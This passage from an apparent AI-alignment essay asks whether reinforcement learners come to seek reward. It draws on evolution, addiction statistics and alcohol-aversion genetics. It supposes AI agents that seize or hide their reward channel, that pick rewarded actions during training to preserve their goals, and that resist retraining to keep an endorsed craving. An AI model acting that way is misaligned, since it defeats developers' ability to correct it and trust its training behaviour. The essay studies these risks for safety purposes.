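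Christiano's other machinery is one candidate for a special feature. A reader commenting on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking"* suggests another. The reader thinks that many people would try wireheading if they could do it reliably, and that people who avoid drugs do so largely because drugs are a bad way of getting reward. On this view, even a person who cared only about reward might refuse heroin after calculating its long-term effect. Suppose that an ordinary day brings a reward of 10 and that each day of delay multiplies reward by 0.99. An ordinary life is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.99), or 1,000. If the drug brings 100 on the first day but only 5 on every day after that, it is worth 100 + 495, or 595, so this person would refuse it.

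Another reader of the same post noted that drugs badly damage a person's capabilities, and that an AI that optimised its reward would have much less of this problem. He offered the spread of obesity as a milder human example. Modern food is far more rewarding than what people ate before the twentieth century, it does not quickly incapacitate them, and they eat a great deal of it. This casts some doubt on the premise that people mostly do not pursue reward, though people may overeat out of habit or because they like food, without any interest in the reward signal.

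A difference between people and machines weakens the argument to the extent that it would have kept people from wireheading even if reinforcement learners normally sought reward. For example, brains are made of cells and computers of silicon, but unless this helps explain why people refuse drugs, it does not raise the probability of restraint under D and so leaves the ratio unchanged.

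## Genetic fitness and the brain's reward as two different targets

Turner drew on evolution as well as human learning. Natural selection favours people who pass on their genes, yet hardly anyone cares about that above all else. He therefore doubted that training on a signal must produce an agent that wants the signal. Christiano thought the evolutionary argument supported Turner's conclusion much better than the comparison with human learning did. Byrnes asked why genetic fitness had come up, since the discussion was about what a brain learns within one lifetime, and a brain gets its reward from things like food, sex and friendship.

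### Selection and learning

*Genetic fitness* is success in passing on genes, including through relatives who carry copies of them. A company that sells rubbish-collecting robots could reproduce the relation between fitness and reward. It ships a thousand robots with varying reward code, some earning points for cans only and others for cans and bottles. Each robot starts with a random policy, learns from its own points for a year and is then scrapped, along with everything it has learned. The company builds next year's robots from the reward code of those whose customers renewed. Renewals correspond to fitness and points to the brain's reward, and no robot ever receives points for a renewal.

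Suppose each cans-only robot leads to three new copies and each cans-and-bottles robot to four, and the two designs start out equally common. After n years the second design's share of the fleet is

4ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 4ⁿ)

which is 57 per cent after one year and 88 per cent after seven. Renewals have changed which robots exist without teaching any robot anything.

In people, the genome takes the place of the reward code. It specifies the innate drives, which train a value function. Byrnes notes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* that this value function starts out random. Midler and Vazquez (2026, *eLife*) similarly treat evolution as optimising the starting condition of a network that then learns. They contrast this with the genetic algorithms that engineers use, in which selection among randomly altered copies of a network does all the optimising.

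The brain also learns much faster than natural selection changes traits. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In that time, natural selection shifts the balance of traits once, and only slightly. What a brain has learned is lost when the person dies, except for what they passed on through culture.

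A person can therefore miss either of two targets. The reward circuits may respond to something that does nothing for fitness, such as an artificial sweetener, or the brain may come to want something other than what the circuits reward. Researchers call both failures "inner misalignment", which helps explain why people confuse them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term in 2019, and its original meaning fitted the comparison with evolution. Byrnes reuses it for the gap between reward and learned values, and warns readers about the double meaning.

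### Five behaviours

The table scores five behaviours against each target. The scores are rough judgements that compare each behaviour with its obvious alternative, such as going hungry instead of eating, and count only fairly immediate reward.

| Behaviour | Genetic fitness | Brain reward | Target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating when hungry | Higher | Higher | Neither |
| Contraception | Usually lower | Little changed, since sex stays rewarding | Fitness |
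| Taking heroin | Lower | Much higher at first | Fitness |
| Refusing heroin | Higher | Lower | Reward |
| Lifelong celibacy with fasting | Lower | Lower, apart from any social approval | Both |

Contraception is the favourite example in this dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. Contraception does suggest that selection for fitness can produce creatures that do not pursue fitness. But a couple who cared only about reward would also have good reason to use it, because they could have sex without losing sleep to a baby. Contraception is therefore about as likely whether or not reward-seeking is the default among reinforcement learners, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence either way.

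Refusing heroin is the case that bears on reward, because the person knowingly gives up a large, immediate reward. The evidence is still ambiguous, since a patient reward-seeker might also refuse, given the long-term harm. Refusing also serves fitness, so natural selection may have given people some reluctance to wirehead.

The person who fasts and stays celibate for life seems to be the best evidence in the table, because neither genetic fitness nor the brain's reward appears to explain the behaviour. But few people live like this, and those who do may be much admired, which is itself rewarding. A celibate aunt who helps to raise her nieces also gains some genetic fitness through them.

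Pope gives another reason to set contraception aside. A modern woman's brain learned from scratch in a world with pharmacies, not in the ancestral environment, so she and her distant ancestor are the products of two separate training runs. People often describe contraception as a failure to generalise, which treats the two as one run, in which evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and they then behaved differently in the modern one. An adult who tries heroin for the first time is closer to what worries AI developers, because a single brain has learned in one set of situations and now faces a new one.

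Some writers deny that humans have missed the fitness target. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges success by the whole species, and by that measure the evolution of human intelligence increased fitness enormously. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, adds that most people want a future containing people much like themselves. The essay regards this as close to wanting one's genes to spread, because selection acts on heritable traits regardless of which molecule carries them.

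People could come much closer to maximizing their genetic fitness, though. In a discussion of the first essay, Byrnes remarked that men could be paying their life savings to donate sperm. A sharper test is whether people would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms solely to spread their genes. I expect very few would, even among devoted parents.

The state of the species hardly matters to the question of reward-seeking, which is about what one trained agent wants. A population can grow whether its members want reward, descendants or neither.

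### Which level AI training resembles

Which row of the table applies depends on what AI training is like. If it is like natural selection, the AI's reward corresponds to genetic fitness, and the relevant human evidence is that people use contraception. If it is like learning within a lifetime, the AI's reward corresponds to the brain's reward, and the relevant evidence is that people refuse heroin.

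The case for selection starts from the fact that training keeps whatever scores well. *Genes did misalignment first* calls natural selection and gradient descent analogous and cites conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which they give the same results. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It nudges each weight in whichever direction improves the score.)

A small example shows how the two can agree. Let half the robots in a fleet grip with a pressure of 4.9 and half with 5.1, and let a robot with pressure w lead to 2w copies, so that the two groups lead to 9.8 and 10.2 copies each. The average pressure in the next fleet is

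(4.9 × 9.8 + 5.1 × 10.2) / (9.8 + 10.2) = 5.002

A gradient method would start with one robot at a pressure of 5 and calculate that each extra unit of pressure brings two more copies. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would also move the pressure to 5.002.

The sums match because both methods adjust the same setting. But in nature, selection adjusts a genome, which has to grow a brain that then learns, whereas a developer applies gradient descent directly to the network. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this difference its main objection to the comparison with evolution. A genome could hardly specify an adult who reliably wants something as abstract as genetic fitness whatever their upbringing, so evolution's failure to produce such adults is weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains the "brain" itself. The comparison would be stronger if developers tried to fix an AI's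 goals by choosing only its architecture and settings such as the learning rate, but nobody is trying to do that.

Pope likewise denies that AI training has two levels as evolution does. Developers do not start millions of learners from scratch, let each take billions of steps, delete them all and then make one small change to the design. He is mainly arguing against the "sharp left turn", a forecast that AI capabilities will suddenly outrun the methods that keep AI safe, much as human capabilities outran natural selection. But he draws the same conclusion about goals, and says that learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison than evolution, though he considers that a very low bar and does not rate the comparison highly.

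*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far. If we discarded a case as evidence whenever we understood its mechanism and found that the mechanism did not carry over to AI, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history, but the comparison of training methods does not depend on that history.

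Evolution does support one modest claim about learning algorithms in general. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, one contributor writes that an agent trained on a reward function will not necessarily have the goal of maximising it, or even know what it is. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts a version of this. The claim is also the weak reading of Turner's conclusion. The stronger reading, that reward-seeking is unusual, needs other support.

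*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another essay from January 2026, compares AI training to dog breeding. Like an AI developer, a breeder decides which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings, whereas people cannot choose what their brains reward, which sometimes includes cruelty and cheating. The essay accepts that the brain's way of learning is closer to gradient descent than breeding is, because the brain and gradient descent both make many small, targeted changes. It then argues that dogs adapted to the homes people gave them rather than acquiring a general aim of maximising fitness, and that trained AIs likewise learn behaviour suited to their training rather than a general aim of maximising reward.

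I doubt that dogs can support the second half of that argument. No dog has the concept of genetic fitness, so no dog could have come to want it. For most of history, people could not have wanted it under that description either, since biologists only defined inclusive fitness in 1964. A language model, however, has read about reward before anyone trains it with reward. The essay itself stresses that gradient descent can give a network abstract concepts that no genome encodes, so one of the best explanations of why dogs do not pursue fitness does not apply to networks. People who refuse heroin are better evidence because they usually know what they are turning down.

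Learning within a lifetime seems the closer match for a language model trained with policy-gradient methods, because reward changes one network's connections a little at a time. However, Charlie Steiner, another contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, notes that future systems might do a lot of *meta-learning*, in which training produces a system that goes on to learn by itself. Training would then resemble evolution, and the system's learning in use would resemble learning within a lifetime.

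### Protecting a goal by seeking reward or by avoiding it

The choice of level matters most for an agent that understands its own training and wants to keep its present goals. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes said that such an agent might avoid situations where reward would change what it values, much as he avoids highly addictive drugs. A reader then described an agent that likes raspberries but expects a high reward for picking blueberries. To keep its liking for raspberries, the agent should leave the blueberries alone on Byrnes's account, but pick them on the account in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

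Suppose first that training selects whole policies in proportion to their reward, and that picking raspberries earns a reward of 4 and picking blueberries earns 10. A third of the policies like raspberries and pick them. Another third like raspberries but pick blueberries as a precaution, and the rest like blueberries and pick them. After one round, the first group's share falls from 33 per cent to 17 per cent, and after five rounds it is about half a per cent. Almost all the remaining policies that like raspberries are ones that pick blueberries, so an agent that wants to keep its liking for raspberries should seek reward.

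Suppose a single agent learns as it goes, using the update rule for value estimates with a learning rate of 0.1. Its estimates start at 4 for raspberries and 0 for blueberries. Five blueberries raise the blueberry estimate to 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and then 4.1, so the agent now rates blueberries above raspberries. If it had foreseen this and wanted to keep its old preference, it would have refused the first blueberry.

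Byrnes attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* mostly concerns model-free learning with an update at the end of each episode, which is somewhat like evolution, while he was thinking of a model-based agent that updates continuously, as a brain does. In his human version of the example, someone with a genetic taste for raspberries who wanted the world to eat more of them might try to have as many descendants as possible, since the descendants would tend to share the taste. The same person should also avoid drugs that would make them stop caring about raspberries. Many people do avoid drugs that would change what they care about, but presumably nobody has ever had children in order to spread a taste for a food.

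Policy-gradient training of a language model fits neither case neatly. Updates usually follow complete episodes, as in the selection case, but they alter one network rather than choosing among rivals with different goals. The effect on the model's goals therefore depends largely on what the reward strengthens. If the model reasons that it will pick blueberries to keep its liking for raspberries, an update may strengthen the whole line of reasoning and so preserve the goal. If the update mainly strengthens picking blueberries, the original goal may fade. We cannot predict which will happen from the update rule alone.

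An agent that protects its goals by seeking reward would look like an eager reward-seeker during training, so people who refuse heroin would be a poor guide to its behaviour. They are a better guide to an agent that protects its goals by avoiding reward. Even then, a person can stay away from heroin dealers, whereas a language model in training must answer whatever prompts its developers choose.

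Another reader suggested using the difference as a test. Developers would mix both kinds of training, label each episode truthfully, and see whether the agent consistently earned more reward when selection acted on whole policies. If it did, they could conclude it was reasoning about its own training. The reader called this kind of scheme hare-brained. The test would work only if the agent believed the labels.

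## What addiction shows when it occurs

Addiction is the main human evidence that a reward channel can come to control a learner's behavior, even when the learner cares about many other things. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people who try a drug become addicted and on what addicted people are seeking.

### How many users become dependent

The usual starting point is *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994), which used a survey of 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. The survey ran from 1990 to 1992 and left out people in institutions. Anyone who had taken a drug even once outside a doctor's instructions counted as a user. A diagnosis of dependence required at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to stop, and the problem had to last a month or keep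 recurring. The paper reports the share of each drug's users who had ever become dependent on it. For cocaine, 16.2 per cent of people had used it and 2.7 per cent had been dependent on it, so 16.7 per cent of users had become dependent and about five in six had not.

This method treats someone who first tried cocaine last month in the same way as someone who first tried it twenty years ago. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, allowed for the difference, using a later American survey that included 2,259 cocaine users and 28,907 drinkers. For each year after first use, their method estimates the chance h that a user who is not yet dependent becomes so. The chance of becoming dependent within T years is then

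P(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

A steady risk of 1.6 per cent a year would add up to about 15 per cent after ten years, close to the 14.8 per cent for cocaine that Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects drug research, quotes from the paper. The real risk is uneven. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues found that half the cases of cocaine dependence appeared within about four years of first use, and half the cases of nicotine dependence within about 27 years.

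| Drug | Users ever dependent, 1990–92 survey | Dependent within ten years of first use, later survey | Dependent over a lifetime, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | – | – |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Stimulants other than cocaine | 11.2% | – | – |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Psychedelics | 4.9% | – | – |

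Apart from nicotine over a lifetime, most people who try one of these drugs never become dependent on it.

The heroin figure is imprecise because so few people in the survey had used heroin. Its standard error of 5.6 points gives a range of roughly 12 to 34 per cent. It may also be too low because the survey excludes users who have died. If 100 people try heroin, 30 become dependent, and ten of those 30 die before the survey, it will find 20 dependent users among 90, or 22 per cent. Anthony and colleagues suspected something like this because they found 64 heroin users aged 35 to 44 but only 13 aged 45 to 54, although the older group was about two-thirds the size of the younger one. Forgetting raises the figure, since people who tried a drug once and don't mention it aren't counted among the users who avoided dependence.

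A 2018 study by Olga Santiago Rivera, Anthony and two colleagues reduced the problem by studying only the first year of heroin use, when fewer users have died or gone to prison. MSUToday's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018), a university news release, reports that they identified more than 1,000 new users in surveys from 2002 to 2016. In a passage reproduced by Drug Policy Facts, they estimate that 23 to 38 per cent became dependent within about twelve months, and that three surveys of people who had ever used heroin average 26 per cent. The lifetime figure should be higher, because it includes people who became dependent in the first year as well as those who did so later. That it isn't higher suggests that lifetime surveys miss many dependent users, although the risk may also have risen in recent years.

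The share of users who develop a problem also depends on how the problem is defined. *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2018) used a 2007 survey of 8,841 Australian adults to estimate the lifetime chance of a "use disorder", a category that includes milder problems than dependence. The estimates were 50.4 per cent for stimulant users, 46.6 per cent for opioid users and 34.1 per cent for cannabis users. Reason's *Heroin Users Are Less Likely to Be Dependent* reports that the share of American heroin users who had ever had such a disorder fell from 63 per cent in 2001–02 to 43 per cent in 2012–13, while the number of people trying heroin rose steeply. In 2012–13, only 25 per cent of users had ever been dependent.

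People who have ever tried a drug may be the wrong group to compare with AI, because they include people who took a single puff of a cigarette, while a machine that controls its reward channel can use it any number of times. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people who had used heroin more than five times, in which 44 per cent met the criteria for abuse or dependence. So more than half did not meet the criteria, despite repeated use.

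Dependence also often ends. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports that 97.6 per cent of participants in an Australian study met the criteria for heroin dependence at the start, and 14.5 per cent did 18 to 20 years later. But the follow-up could include only survivors, and 83 per cent of them had used another substance in the previous month.

### What an addicted person wants

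For many years, the standard explanation of addiction was that people first take a drug for pleasure and later take it to escape withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) lists facts that this does not explain. People take nicotine although it is not strongly pleasant, and become addicted to cocaine although its withdrawal is weak. Many people also relapse months or years after completing a detoxification programme, when they have no withdrawal left to escape.

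Berridge and Robinson's theory, described in *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), separates "wanting" from liking. Liking is the pleasure of consuming something. "Wanting" is a pull towards a thing or cues that signal it, and it depends on dopamine. The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which is a desire for a goal the person could state. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react, and the change can last for years. The pull towards the drug then grows while the pleasure does not, which they say is possible because different brain circuits produce the two. A man who has been clean for a year might walk past the corner where he used to buy and feel a strong urge for something he no longer enjoys.

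A cue can become attractive in its own right. *The dark side of emotion* describes how rats given stimulants compulsively pressed a lever for a signal that had only accompanied water.

People's memories of opioids only partly fit the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. In *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk*, almost two-thirds of 394 opioid addicts recalled no comfort from their first dose, so immediate pleasure is a poor explanation of why they took a second. But after they became dependent, 343 out of 396 reported pleasure. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, the theory predicts that "wanting" grows even if liking stays constant or declines, but these addicts apparently came to like the drug more. Some of the pleasure they reported may have been relief from withdrawal, which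 is hard to distinguish from pleasure in a questionnaire.

Habit in the strict sense, an automatic response to a stimulus, cannot fully explain long-term addiction. An addict whose dealer goes to prison finds another dealer, borrows from somebody new and invents a fresh excuse. None of these actions has been rewarded before in that form, so they look like steps in a plan, which suggests that the addict still wants something and is not simply carrying out a routine. Habit may still play a part. Everitt and Robbins propose that drug use moves from choice to habit to compulsion, and *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* summarises their evidence that brain activity shifts from the lower to the upper part of the striatum during this progression.

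### Two syringes

In one sense, a severely dependent heroin user easily passes Turner's choice test. He gives up food, work and friends for a chemical that raises part of his reward signal. But he might care about heroin the way other people care about their dogs, as something in the world that he has learned to value through reward. To find out, an experimenter would have to separate the drug from the signal.

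In a thought experiment, a heroin user chooses between two syringes with truthful labels. The first contains heroin plus an additive that stops it from raising the reward signal but leaves the familiar warm feeling and the relief from withdrawal. The second raises the reward signal but has no effect the user can feel. Nobody can make either syringe today, but the explanations predict different choices.

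| What drives the user | First choice | Reward-seeker? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal itself | The second syringe, and later anything that raises the signal further | Yes |
| The feeling heroin gives | The first syringe | No |
| Relief from withdrawal | The first syringe during withdrawal, otherwise neither | No |
| A cue-triggered pull | Whichever syringe looks more like the usual dose | No |
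| A habit | Whichever syringe fits the old routine | No |

Only the first choice counts, since later doses could train the user to prefer the second syringe.

Little in the research on addiction suggests that anyone belongs in the top row. Users do replace one drug with another, but they would do this whether they wanted the reward signal or wanted to feel less anxious. People also became addicted to opium and alcohol for thousands of years before anyone had heard of dopamine, so they could not have wanted the reward signal under that description, much as they could not have wanted genetic fitness.

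Turner's account of learning explains most of this without assuming any reward-seeking. Each dose would strengthen the thoughts and actions that came before it, such as remembering the dealer's number or walking to the corner. This would leave a person strongly drawn to heroin and to everything connected with it, including the corner. Robinson and Berridge would also predict the attraction to the corner.

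This reading is only mildly reassuring. If the rubbish robot comes to press its own reward button in the same way, the floor stays dirty whether or not the robot has any concept of reward. Reinforcement can also produce more than a reflex. It has given the addict who replaces a dealer a new goal, which he pursues with his ordinary intelligence. A robot with such a goal might hide the button from the cleaners. However, addiction does not support the fear that a learner will set out to capture a reward channel it has never used, because every addict became addicted only after a first dose, usually taken for some other reason.

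### Willing and unwilling addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished addicts by their attitude to their craving. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. He takes the drug anyway and feels that the craving has overpowered him. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has desires but does not care which one he acts on.

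All three take the drug, so the choice test gives the same result for each. The surveys do not separate them either, since failed attempts to stop are only one of the nine signs of dependence. One person can even go back and forth. A 1986 case report by Portenoy and colleagues describes a patient who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode implanted for pain. She repeatedly begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

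The difference would matter a great deal in a machine because it could affect whether the machine accepts retraining. A robot that was unwillingly attached to its reward button might report the problem and accept retraining. A willing one would expect retraining to remove a desire it endorses, so it would have a reason to prevent retraining as a form of goal preservation.

Many addicts wish they could stop wanting the drug. Byrnes thinks this is because people have many innate drives, which give rise to many preferences, and the appeal of the drug is only one of them. A mother who uses heroin still loves her daughter and still cares what her sister thinks of her. The craving threatens both relationships, so she wants to be rid of it.

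Byrnes then considers an AI that gets reward only when somebody presses a button, because its designers have removed every other drive. He calls this a terrible plan and compares the AI's condition to clinical depression, in which music, company and curiosity lose their appeal. Nothing would compete with the button, and the AI would have no reason to wish it cared about something else.

That seems right about conflict between goals. But Robinson and Berridge describe another kind of conflict, between an urge triggered by a cue and a person's considered judgement, which might not require many drives. Suppose the single-drive AI has learned a habit of pressing a small button that gives ten points but breaks a larger button worth a thousand. By planning ahead, the AI could recognise the habit as a mistake and try to remove it. Like an unwilling addict, it would want to change itself, but only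 to get more reward. So a wish to be free of a particular craving is weak evidence that an agent values anything besides reward.

### Many copies and one serious failure

If about one in six people who try cocaine becomes dependent, five in six do not, and a person deciding whether to worry about one friend might take some comfort from that. A developer releasing a powerful AI is in a different position. There may be thousands of copies at work, and a single copy that seized its reward channel and defended it might do serious harm. If each of n copies has a probability p of failing in this way, and the copies are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

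1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 15 per cent, ten copies have an 80 per cent chance of at least one failure. Even if p is only 0.1 per cent, the chance is above 99.99 per cent with 10,000 copies. None of the survey percentages is an estimate of p for an AI, but the argument requires only that p is above zero and that n, the number of copies, is large.

However, copies of one model are not independent samples, because they share the same learned weights. If one copy is resistant because of its weights, the others are too. Drug users differ from one another, which is partly why only some become dependent. Robinson and Berridge list genes, sex, hormones and past stress among the influences on whether a drug sensitises someone's dopamine system.

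Suppose p, the chance that a given copy fails, is 1 per cent, and there are 10,000 copies. If they fail independently, about 100 will fail, and at least one failure is practically certain. If the shared weights mean that either every copy fails or none does, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 fail. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the shared weights reduce the danger from near certainty to 1 per cent. They make things worse, however, if developers could contain a few failures but not thousands at once.

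Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they have the same weights but receive different instructions and tools. Some may also find an unprotected reward channel. If one situation in a million leads a model to tamper with its reward, ten million situations will produce about ten cases.

Sharing weights makes testing more useful because the results for one copy of a model apply to every copy, whereas watching one person refuse cocaine tells us little about their neighbour. If 10,000 independent trials produce no tampering, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case at least 95 per cent of the time. That still allows up to 3,000 cases in ten million uses. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the model will meet after release, including any in which it can reach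 its real reward channel for the first time.

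## Why most people avoid drugs: values or built-in safeguards

Most people never try heroin, so surveys of its users leave them out. Turner's argument assumes that they abstain because they care more about other things than about reward. If something else keeps them away, such as the risk of arrest or nausea, their abstinence is much weaker evidence about how reward affects a learner.

### The rival explanations

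A reader of Turner's essay pointed out that drugs bring risks of illness, addiction and arrest, and that first-time users cannot be sure how a drug will affect them. Cautious people might therefore refuse drugs even if they cared only about pleasure. Price and stigma could also deter them. The body limits drug use too, because some drugs cause nausea and many become less rewarding as tolerance develops. Natural selection may also have given people an aversion to certain drugs or made those drugs less rewarding, much as a programmer patches a fault without redesigning the program.

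One way to tell these explanations apart is to remove a deterrent and see whether people start taking the drug.

| Explanation for abstaining | Test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Illness, law, price or stigma** | Offer a safe, legal, cheap and respectable drug | Most abstainers start |
| **Uncertainty** | Give people reliable information about the effects | Those who expect to enjoy it start |
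| **Nausea, fullness or tolerance** | Block the bodily reaction | Users take more, and some abstainers start |
| **An evolved aversion or weakened reward** | Compare people who have it with similar people who lack it | Those who lack it use more |
| **Learned values** | Remove any of the other deterrents | Most abstainers still refuse |

These explanations overlap. A father who refuses cocaine because he fears a heart attack may fear it mainly for his children's sake, in which case his values explain his restraint. But a patient reward-seeker would also fear the heart attack, since it would end all later reward. Fear of illness therefore fits both the first and last rows.

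### Did selection make people reluctant?

Byrnes believes that the human brain learns by reinforcement, and since he does not want to take cocaine, he infers that reinforcement learning need not make an agent want it. In 2025 a reader put the evolutionary explanation to him. The reader argued instead, from the same fact, that learning within a lifetime could not fully explain people's reluctance to wirehead, and that this reluctance must come from selection over generations.

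The reader imagined an agent that learns to like having a button pressed. An unintelligent agent would be just as happy with a video of the button, a smarter one would want the real button, and an even smarter one would trace the button's wire to its own reward circuit. The reader doubted that learning alone would reliably stop an agent at the middle stage, where it wants the real button. They thought evolution had set the right stage for people, and that developers might have to do something similar for AI from outside the agent.

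Byrnes has a good answer to the first step. An agent that keeps learning would watch the video, receive no reward and lose interest, much as a depressed woman who used to love jazz turns it off when it no longer gives her pleasure. The last step is harder to answer because the wire does deliver reward. Byrnes relies on foresight here, because an agent that has never tried the wire judges the plan by its present values.

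Tomasik (2014), in an essay on whether animals and AIs would fake their own rewards, describes how natural selection could discourage this behaviour, known as wireheading. Animals that prefer their next dose to food or sex leave fewer descendants, so if a drug is common enough, selection will eventually favour animals that find it less rewarding. He also argues that simple reinforcement learners would exploit a single source of reward until they died of exhaustion, unless boredom or diminishing returns stopped them. Selection can produce diminishing returns because a tenth meal helps survival less than the first.

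A patch against one particular drug would spread slowly. In the simplest model, carriers of a protective gene leave 1 + s times as many descendants as other people, and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers after n generations is

ratioₙ = ratio₀ × (1 + s)ⁿ

If carriers start at 1 per cent of the population and have a 2 per cent advantage, they need about 232 generations, or about 4,600 years, to reach 50 per cent. Heroin went on sale in the 1890s. In the six or so generations since, the carriers' share would have risen from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

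Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, suggests that selection may be favoring a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, but acknowledges that such a change takes generations. People have drunk alcohol for thousands of years, so a safeguard specific to it could have evolved. Heroin is much newer, so reluctance to take it would need a more general safeguard.

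Olds's rats are evidence against a very general built-in safeguard. Their ancestors faced the same selection against pursuing useless rewards as ours did, yet the rats kept pressing a lever that sent electric current into their brains. A safeguard might still work before the first experience, which is when most people refuse heroin. The experiment couldn't test this, because nobody can tell a rat in advance what the lever does.

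Selection might also work through what people value. Tomasik adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" into a device that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were perfectly happy. He represents a person's goals as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on their own happiness, 0.5 on that of each of two children and a brother, 0.3 on a spouse's and 0.1 on a best friend's. Suppose the machine would raise the user's happiness by 10 points, while the user's absence would cost each of the other five people 6 points. The total changes by

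10 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) × 6 = −1.4

so the person refuses. This looks like restraint based on values, but Tomasik explains the weight on children and siblings by natural selection. Selection need not have installed any dislike of experience machines if it installed love of one's children. The contrast between values and evolved safeguards is then less sharp than it first appears.

### A gene that makes alcohol unpleasant

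Alcohol allows a direct test of a built-in deterrent. The body converts alcohol into acetaldehyde, which causes discomfort, and then converts acetaldehyde into acetate, which does not. A variant of the gene *ALDH2* greatly slows the second step. Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology* that acetaldehyde can build up in carriers after a drink and cause severe discomfort, often with a flushed face. People inherit one of each parent's two copies of the gene at random, so comparing carriers with non-carriers is a little like a randomised experiment.

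*Alcohol metabolism genes and risks of site‐specific cancers in Chinese adults* (Im, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison in 60,835 Chinese men. The table leaves out former regular drinkers.

| Copies of the slow variant | Abstain | Drink occasionally | Drink in most weeks | Average alcohol per week | Smoke regularly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9.8% | 33.3% | 46.0% | 143 g | 60.9% |
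| **One** | 31.2% | 46.5% | 16.5% | 35 g | 61.1% |
| **Two** | 71.2% | 26.4% | 1.2% | 2 g | 59.8% |

Having two copies of the gene variant nearly eliminates regular drinking but barely affects smoking. If carriers drank less because they were more cautious or more devoted to their families, we would expect them to smoke less too. A bodily reaction therefore seems able to produce restraint without any broader change in what a person values.

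The effect on dependence is just as large. *Combinations of alcohol-induced flushing with genetic polymorphisms of alcohol and aldehyde dehydrogenases* (Yokoyama et al., 2021) compared 3,721 Japanese men with alcohol dependence and 610 men who had come for routine health checks. Of the 610, 42 had two copies of the slow variant. At the same rate, about 256 of the dependent men would have had two copies, but none did. A separate variant that speeds up acetaldehyde production also protects people. *The Genetics of Alcohol Metabolism*, a 2007 review, reports that among Chinese people in Taiwan, one copy cuts the odds of alcoholism to 0.19 times those of a non-carrier, and two copies to 0.12 times.

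Some people stop flushing, which comes close to removing the deterrent. Among men with one copy of the slow *ALDH2* variant and two of the faster-producing one, Yokoyama and colleagues counted 42 dependent men and 108 comparison men who still flushed. Among those who had flushed only when they were younger, they counted 129 dependent men and 27 comparison men. The odds ratio is

(129 / 27) / (42 / 108) ≈ 12.3

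or 14.7 after adjustment for age. This is what the built-in explanation predicts, although heavy drinking might itself wear away the flush. To check the order of events, the researchers asked 66 dependent patients when their flushing had stopped. The average answer was age 25.7, about when they began to drink habitually and some 26 years before their first hospital visit for an alcohol problem. The fading thus usually came long before the serious problems, if the patients remembered correctly.

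The gene still accounts for only part of people's restraint. In Im and colleagues' sample, 34 per cent of men drank in most weeks. If all the men drank like those without the slow variant, the figure would be 46 per cent, so the variant explains about 12 percentage points of the 66 per cent who do not drink regularly. Only 2 per cent of the women drank in most weeks, although women can inherit the variant too and most people in the sample lacked it. Social norms are a likely reason, but women might follow them because they fear disapproval or because they agree with them, and neither Chinese study set out to separate these motives. The variant cannot explain restraint in Europe or Africa, where it is essentially absent according to *Alcohol consumption*, a 2026 review.

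Asking people why they abstain is of limited help, because they may not know. Yokoyama and colleagues found that dependent patients were often surprised to learn that they carried the slow variant, because they had flushed only briefly or never. Someone who says he just doesn't like beer could be reporting a taste, a value or the effect of an enzyme. People can report only the reasons they recognise in themselves, so surveys cannot establish what they would do if a deterrent disappeared.

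### Medicines that deter and medicines that blunt craving

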